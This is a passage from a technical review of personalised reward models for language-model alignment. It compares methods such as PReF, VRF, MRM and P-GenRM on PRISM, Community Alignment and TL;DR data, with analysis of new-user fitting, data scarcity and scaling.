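If the personal deviations don't help because people made too few comparisons, they should begin to help as data accumulate. A rough calculation indicates how much data that would take. Suppose the shared reward predicts 67% of choices and perfect knowledge of each person's preferences would raise this to 70%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with normally distributed reward gaps, personal differences would then have about a third of the variance of the shared reward. Suppose also that these differences lie along eight directions that the model has already learned. Personal weights would then improve accuracy by about half a percentage point for a user with 15 comparisons. With 135 comparisons, the number used for training from a typical user in the Community Alignment test, the gain would be nearly two points.

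Data scarcity is therefore a good explanation for the PRISM result, because even a sizeable personal component would be almost undetectable there. It is a weaker explanation for Community Alignment, where a gain of two points would have been easy to detect and the users with the most data gained nothing. Personal differences in Community Alignment must be smaller than in this example, spread over many more directions, or outside what RBD can represent.

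The results on TL;DR fit the scarcity explanation better. LoRe gained half a point over a single reward with 100 or 150 comparisons per labeller, while Dong and colleagues' user embeddings gained four points with far more data. The two experiments also used different models, so the amount of data may not fully explain the gap.

Noisy choices would have much the same effect. When people choose carelessly or hardly care which reply they get, each comparison gives less information about them, so learning their weights takes more comparisons. Noise affects the shared direction less because errors average out over thousands of choices by different people. If all disagreement came from inconsistent choices, there would be no individual differences in preference to learn, and more data would not help.

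Asking people to judge the same pair twice would directly measure how much of the disagreement is noise. If they changed their own answers about as often as they disagreed with others, most of it would be noise. With Community Alignment's shared prompts, researchers could also check whether two people who agree unusually often on half of the prompts they have in common also do so on the other half. We would expect this if people's tastes are stable, but pure noise would produce no relation between the two halves.

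The frozen features may also omit what people disagree about. Skywork-Reward learned to score general quality, so its developers had no reason to preserve differences that matter to only some users. If those differences are missing, a personalised model should improve when training can change the features, as Park and colleagues found on TL;DR.

Fine-tuning the base model seems to make little difference to a single shared reward on PRISM. In *PEBS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other participants' choices scored 64.0% on 278 people absent from training, while Cai and colleagues' single reward on frozen features scored 64.2% on unseen users. The test sets and base models differ, but there is no sign that frozen features limit the shared reward, though they could still limit personal ones.

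Neither planted control tests whether Skywork-Reward's frozen features contain a given preference. In both, the researchers defined the preferences as directions in that feature space, so the features were bound to contain them. A stronger control would define a preference by a property of the text, such as sarcasm, have people or another model label the replies for it, and check whether RBD can recover the preference from the features.

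Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that datasets contain replies too similar to reveal what people want. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using nationally representative samples. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose one of four replies. Three covered the two ends and the middle of a dimension of values, and the fourth was a language model's default reply. For most prompts, the dimension was either traditional versus secular values or economic and physical security versus self-expression.

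Participants' choices covered both dimensions, but 21 language models' English replies to the same prompts almost always leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants' scores fell within the range the models covered. Asking one model for diverse replies raised the share of sets with a security-minded reply from 30% to 53%, and it had also helped with traditional values.

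The researchers then tested how this affects training on PRISM. They had GPT-4o relabel the comparisons as if one person with a fixed value had made them all, then used these labels to steer two Llama models towards that value. With PRISM's original replies, none of their four training and prompting methods reliably shifted what the models wrote. With deliberately varied, model-generated replies to the same prompts, the fine-tuned models beat the original models about 70 to 90% of the time. A shortage of comparisons per person can't explain the failure, because the simulated person labelled the whole dataset. However, the researchers measured the values in new replies and did not test whether a reward model could predict the choices.

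This argument fits the lack of signal on PRISM, but it also predicts that individual preferences should appear in Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built with varied replies. RBD found none there. The test may have diluted them by pooling first and later turns, since Zhang and colleagues describe the mix of three varied replies and one default for the first turn of each conversation. Eldagla and colleagues also used only English comparisons, which leaves out many of the differences between countries. Running RBD on first turns alone, with users from several countries, would test the explanation more fairly.

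It is also unclear from the survey how stable people's values are from one prompt to the next. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven per dimension if they were evenly divided. If all participants were identical and picked among the three value-laden replies at random, their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and there would be some participants in every corner of the chart. The variety of choices shows that people want replies that models rarely write, but a user model works only to the extent that each person consistently prefers the same kind of reply. Comparing each participant's scores on two halves of the prompts would measure that consistency.

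## Adding new users and enlarging the user base

A user who arrives after training has no row in the table of user weights. P-RLHF represents such a user with the generic embedding and any text they have supplied. Newcomers who supply no text all get the same replies, and their choices have no effect until the operator retrains the system or fits weights for them separately.

An operator can fit a new user's weights for a soft prompt by freezing the centres and the base model and adjusting only K numbers. However, each adjustment requires running the user's comparisons forwards and backwards through the whole base model, and the loss could have several local minima. A linear reward head avoids both problems, so most research on new users uses one.

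### Fitting K weights to a newcomer's answers

With the shared reward functions φ frozen, the system runs each pair of replies through the network once and records z = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l), which is K numbers. It then looks for the weights w that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log\sigma(w\cdot z_j)\;+\;\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where β here sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. Finally, it stores w and scores every later reply as w · φ(x, y). This is a logistic regression with only K unknowns, so the calculation takes a fraction of a second.

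The number of comparisons the system needs from a user grows in proportion to K. If the K functions are standardised and uncorrelated, N comparisons leave a total squared error of at least 4K/N in the user's weights, before any penalty is applied. For a user whose true weights have length 1, reducing the squared error to 0.25 takes about 16K comparisons, which is 32 for two functions, 160 for ten and 1,600 for a hundred. Fitting a separate weight for each of LoRe's 4,096 features would take about 65,000.

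### Choosing which questions to ask

Shenfeld and colleagues' system, PReF, reduces the number of answers it needs by choosing its questions. After each answer, it computes the matrix

$$H = \sum_j \sigma'(w\cdot z_j)\,z_j z_j^{\top} + \beta I,$$

which measures how much the answers so far reveal about each direction in the space of weights. The derivative σ′ is ¼ when a choice is a toss-up and close to 0 when it is a foregone conclusion, so answers that the model could already predict count for little. PReF then looks for a pair of replies whose difference z makes zᵀH⁻¹z as large as possible.

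Suppose there are two functions, length and formality. A new user has judged ten pairs that differ by 1 in length alone and two that differ by 1 in formality alone. With β = 0.5 and weights still near zero, the diagonal entries of H are 3 for length and 1 for formality. Another question about length would score ⅓ and one about formality would score 1, so PReF asks about formality. The scores would become equal after eight such questions. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, 15 questions chosen this way worked better than 40 random ones.

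In those experiments, GPT-4o played different users and made their choices. In the Attributes dataset, each of 84 users has two traits, such as a liking for concise and humorous replies, drawn from seven pairs of opposites. The researchers also used PRISM's profiles, but not its participants' choices, because they needed several people's opinions of the same pair of replies. Instead, they had GPT-4o play 50 participants for each of 2,262 prompts. One reply in each pair was rewritten to suit a participant, to guarantee a contrast between the two.

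With fewer than ten answers from a new simulated user, PReF's AUC (a measure of prediction accuracy on which guessing scores 50%) was 10 to 15% higher than that of a single reward. Five answers were enough for PReF to overtake the single reward. A separate reward model for each user did poorly with so few answers and needed more than 500 to reach its full accuracy, about 25 times as many as PReF. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, using more than six reward functions brought little further improvement.

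Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with PAL and VPL. The table covers new users in the Attributes dataset. (The paper calls these figures win rates in one place and AUC in another.)

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

PReF and VPL start level, but only PReF keeps improving after ten answers.

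PReF was then tested on real people, which almost no other work on new users has done. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT (28 according to the main text, 25 according to the appendix). Each chose between replies to 30 prompts. PReF picked the first 15 questions and used the answers to fit the volunteer's weights on reward functions it had learned from the simulated users in Attributes. The other 15 compared a GPT-4o reply with a personalised revision of it. The volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

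So functions learned from simulated users can produce replies that real people like better. It is less clear whether the volunteers' individual weights contributed to this. PReF generated a pool of revisions with random traits and picked the one that scored highest under the volunteer's weights. If most volunteers in this rather uniform group liked confident and concise replies, for example, the same revision would have scored highest for nearly everyone. Showing some volunteers a revision picked for somebody else would have revealed whether the individual weights mattered. However, some volunteers chose the personalised reply almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The researchers suggest that their seven attributes may have missed what the second group cared about.

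### Starting from the average user

PReF's penalty pulls a newcomer's weights towards zero, where all replies have the same reward. This is a poor place to start, because the average user's preferences are usually a better guess than indifference. Penalising the distance from the population's average weights instead would give a newcomer the shared reward at first, and move away from it only as answers came in. (Eldagla and colleagues' model works in much this way, though, and its personal deviations didn't help new users in Community Alignment.)

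The choice of starting point may explain why PReF did badly in a re-run by other researchers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (April 2026) tested it on the most diverse population of simulated users in Personal-LLM. PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new ones, far below the 90.5% of a single reward. Each new user supplied nine answers, which isn't many for the six to eight weights that PReF normally fits.

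Cai and colleagues' MRM gives a new user the weights it learned from the training users, then adjusts them by only one short step, which has much the same effect as strongly penalising departures from the average. On new users alone, it beat a single reward model with the same features by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 to 1.3 points on TL;DR, where each new labeller supplied 50 comparisons.

Cai and colleagues also varied the number of answers from each new user and plotted the accuracies without giving figures. All the methods improved with more answers, and MRM was the most accurate throughout, with its clearest lead when answers were few. LoRe, which fits each new user's weights from scratch, improved noticeably only with larger numbers of answers.

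The April 2026 paper's own method, VRF (variational reward factorisation), also avoids starting from scratch, and it tries to keep track of how much the system has learned about a user. An encoder trained on other users turns each of the newcomer's comparisons into a bell curve, with a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each of 64 coordinates. VRF then multiplies the curves together, which for each coordinate gives

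$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_j \mu_j/\sigma_j^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

Comparisons with a small variance count for more, and the combined variance shrinks with each answer. Each shared reward function has its own bell curve in the same space, and the function gets more weight the closer its curve is to the user's.

The combined variance doesn't depend on whether a user's answers agree. If two comparisons each have a variance of 1, the combined variance is ½ whether their means are 1 and 1 or 1 and −1, even though the second pair is contradictory. Only the combined mean changes, from 1 to 0. A user with contradictory answers may end up between several reward functions and so get a mixture of them.

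VRF makes cautious predictions for such mixtures. Its training loss divides the predicted reward gap by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² measures how much the functions disagree about the pair, given the user's weights. If two equally weighted functions give gaps of 3 and −1, the mean gap is 1 and s² is 4, so the predicted probability falls from 73% to 65%. Because this corrects for disagreement between functions rather than a shortage of data, someone whose taste really is an even mixture gets the same cautious prediction even after a thousand consistent answers.

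The table shows the accuracy the VRF paper reports for new users, who each supplied 9 answers in Personal-LLM, 50 in TL;DR and about 10 in PRISM.

| Method | Personal-LLM, most diverse | TL;DR, 150 per training user | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

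On simulated users, VRF is well ahead. On real choices, it beats the single reward by 2.0 points on TL;DR and 1.4 on PRISM, but some of that gain may not come from knowing the user. When VRF was trained with the ordinary loss, as the single reward was, its overall accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the single reward's. VRF's lead over PAL on PRISM was also largest, at 1.9 points, when each new user had given only one answer. One answer reveals very little about a user, so that lead probably comes from a better default. Testing VRF with another user's answers as input would show how much of its gain depends on the user's own answers.

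The features a reward model uses matter more than how the model handles new users. Cai and colleagues' single reward scored 64.2% for new PRISM users with features from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while VRF scored 61.6% with a 0.6-billion-parameter base model. VRF's test pairs should have been easier, because they set each participant's highest-rated reply against the lowest-rated.

Once the base model has processed a new user's comparisons, VRF finds the user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while PAL, LoRe and PReF take 83 to 114 milliseconds to fit them. For a million users, that adds up to about 10 minutes for VRF and 23 to 32 hours for the others.

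### Borrowing from similar users

When someone has given only a few answers, a system can also look up what similar people like. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with written profiles. Its reward model is a language model that reads a user's past choices, describes the user, lists weighted criteria for each prompt and scores replies against them. The same person can therefore get different criteria for music recommendations and for moral philosophy, which a fixed set of K weights doesn't allow.

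To find similar users, the system turns users' descriptions into vectors and groups them around 50 prototypes with k-means, then adjusts the prototypes to help predict choices. It assigns a newcomer to the nearest prototype and picks the most similar users in that group. It scores each reply several times using the newcomer's own description and several times using those of the similar users, then adds the two averages.

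The researchers tested this on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. The benchmark included only users whose choices seemed open to personalisation, so the gains may be larger than they would be for the public. The figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter version and have standard errors of up to 1.9 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.9 on PRISM.

| Scores from own description | Scores from similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
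|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 0 | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

A single reward trained on data from the same two sources scored 67.2% and 63.3%. Most of the improvement from repeated scoring comes from averaging out the language model's randomness. Replacing four of the eight scores with neighbours' scores added 0.1 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.4 on PRISM, which is well within the error. Using 16 neighbours instead of eight gave worse results than using none. Scores from neighbours alone did worse than the single reward on both datasets, by more than five points on PRISM. This is discouraging for hard clustering because it suggests that people with similar descriptions don't make similar enough choices to stand in for one another.

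Zhang, Lin and colleagues also varied the number of past choices available for each Chatbot Arena user. Accuracy was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The personalised model did worse than the single reward when it had only one or two choices per user.

For a stricter test on new users, they gave the system three past interactions per user from a different dataset, LaMP-QA, and had it rank six language models by the quality of their answers. They compared its rankings with those of three leading language models that were given each user's detailed requirements. The average rank correlation over three topics was 0.638, against 0.619 for a general model with 235 billion parameters. With six items to rank, a correlation can change only in steps of 0.057, so the lead amounts to a net difference of one step in one of the three topics.

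*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) has users share training instead of scores, while keeping their comparisons on their own devices. Each user states how much they care about objectives such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, and has an "aligner", a small model that revises a larger model's replies. The system groups users first by which objectives their aligner currently serves worst, given those priorities, and then by the direction in which it needs to improve. Each group trains a common starting aligner, which a new user in that group adapts with 20 examples.

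This resembles Cai and colleagues' learned starting weights, except that each group has its own starting point. In a preliminary test with 15 users, shared starting points raised the hypervolume, which measures how well a set of models covers the trade-offs between objectives, from 0.728 to 0.820. The baseline was aligners that each user trained alone from a random start, so the test shows the benefit of sharing but not of grouping. The task is also easier than in LoRe or PReF, because users state their priorities and the system doesn't have to infer them from choices.

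### Written summaries instead of weights

PLUS handles new users the same way as existing ones. Its language model writes a summary of what is known about each person, without fitting anything.

A summary also remains usable after changes that make stored weights useless. The centres aren't unique, so retraining them can produce a different set even from the same data, and every user's weights then have to be fitted again. The operator must therefore keep each user's comparisons as well as their K weights. Summaries can be reused with a new reward model, though a model trained with different summaries may use them less well.

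But a summary can only contain what someone can put into words. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with the instructions that PRISM's participants had written for an ideal assistant. Replies that followed the instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's won 76.7% after five answers and 80.2% after ten. However, the comparison favoured PReF because GPT-4o played the participants using their whole profiles, including their values and the qualities they rated as important. Its answers therefore gave PReF information that the instructions didn't contain. A trained summariser such as PLUS might have done better with the same answers.

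### Storage, shared vectors and accuracy per user

Claims that a method "scales" to many users can mean three things. One is storage, where a cluster-based model has a clear advantage because each new user adds only K numbers.

Cai and colleagues tested scalability in terms of storage, not accuracy, by counting each method's trainable parameters as the number of users grew. MRM had the fewest throughout. Its count grows linearly with the number of users, as PAL's and LoRe's do, although they describe only the other two as linear and call MRM's growth limited. MRM's count grows more slowly because it stores only two weights per user. VPL and GPO have a constant number of parameters, but they work from a user's past choices, so the operator has to store those choices or something computed from them.

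Enlarging the user base also provides more data for learning the shared vectors. In the earlier estimate for mixtures, the squared error per user was K/N from the user's own weights plus dK/(mN) from the centres, assuming a noise variance of 1 and no penalty. With ten centres and 20 comparisons per person, this gives the following:

| Training users | Error from own weights | Error from centres, 100 features | Error from centres, 4,096 features |
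|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.002 |

The two errors are equal when there are as many users as features. With 4,096 features, that would take more users than PRISM or Community Alignment has, so a larger dataset could still improve the centres considerably. With 100 features, a thousand users are already plenty.

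The third meaning, accuracy for each user, is the one users would notice. Adding users soon stops improving it, because the error from a person's own weights stays at 0.5. Growth can even do harm if new users bring new tastes, because the operator must then either leave those tastes out or add centres. Going from 10 to 20 centres doubles the error in everyone's weights, including people whose tastes the first 10 already covered.

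Very few experiments have varied the number of training users. Li and colleagues increased the number of simulated workers from 10 to 40, each with one of the same two preferences. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on increasing amounts of their simulated PRISM data, with at most about 1,200 training users, and found that accuracy kept improving. But they did not separate the effect of adding users from that of adding pairs of replies, so either could explain the improvement. The other tests used a fixed number of users: about 640 PRISM participants for Cai and colleagues, 623 for VRF, and 1,000 simulated users for VRF's test on Personal-LLM.

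None of these experiments took place in a deployed service, and no company appears to have published how well a cluster-based model predicts each user's choices as its user base grows. Researchers could test this on a smaller scale with Community Alignment by training models on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 of its participants, with the same number of comparisons from each, and testing every model on the same newcomers. Training a single reward for all users on each sample would show whether any improvement came from better personalisation or just from a better reward for everyone.
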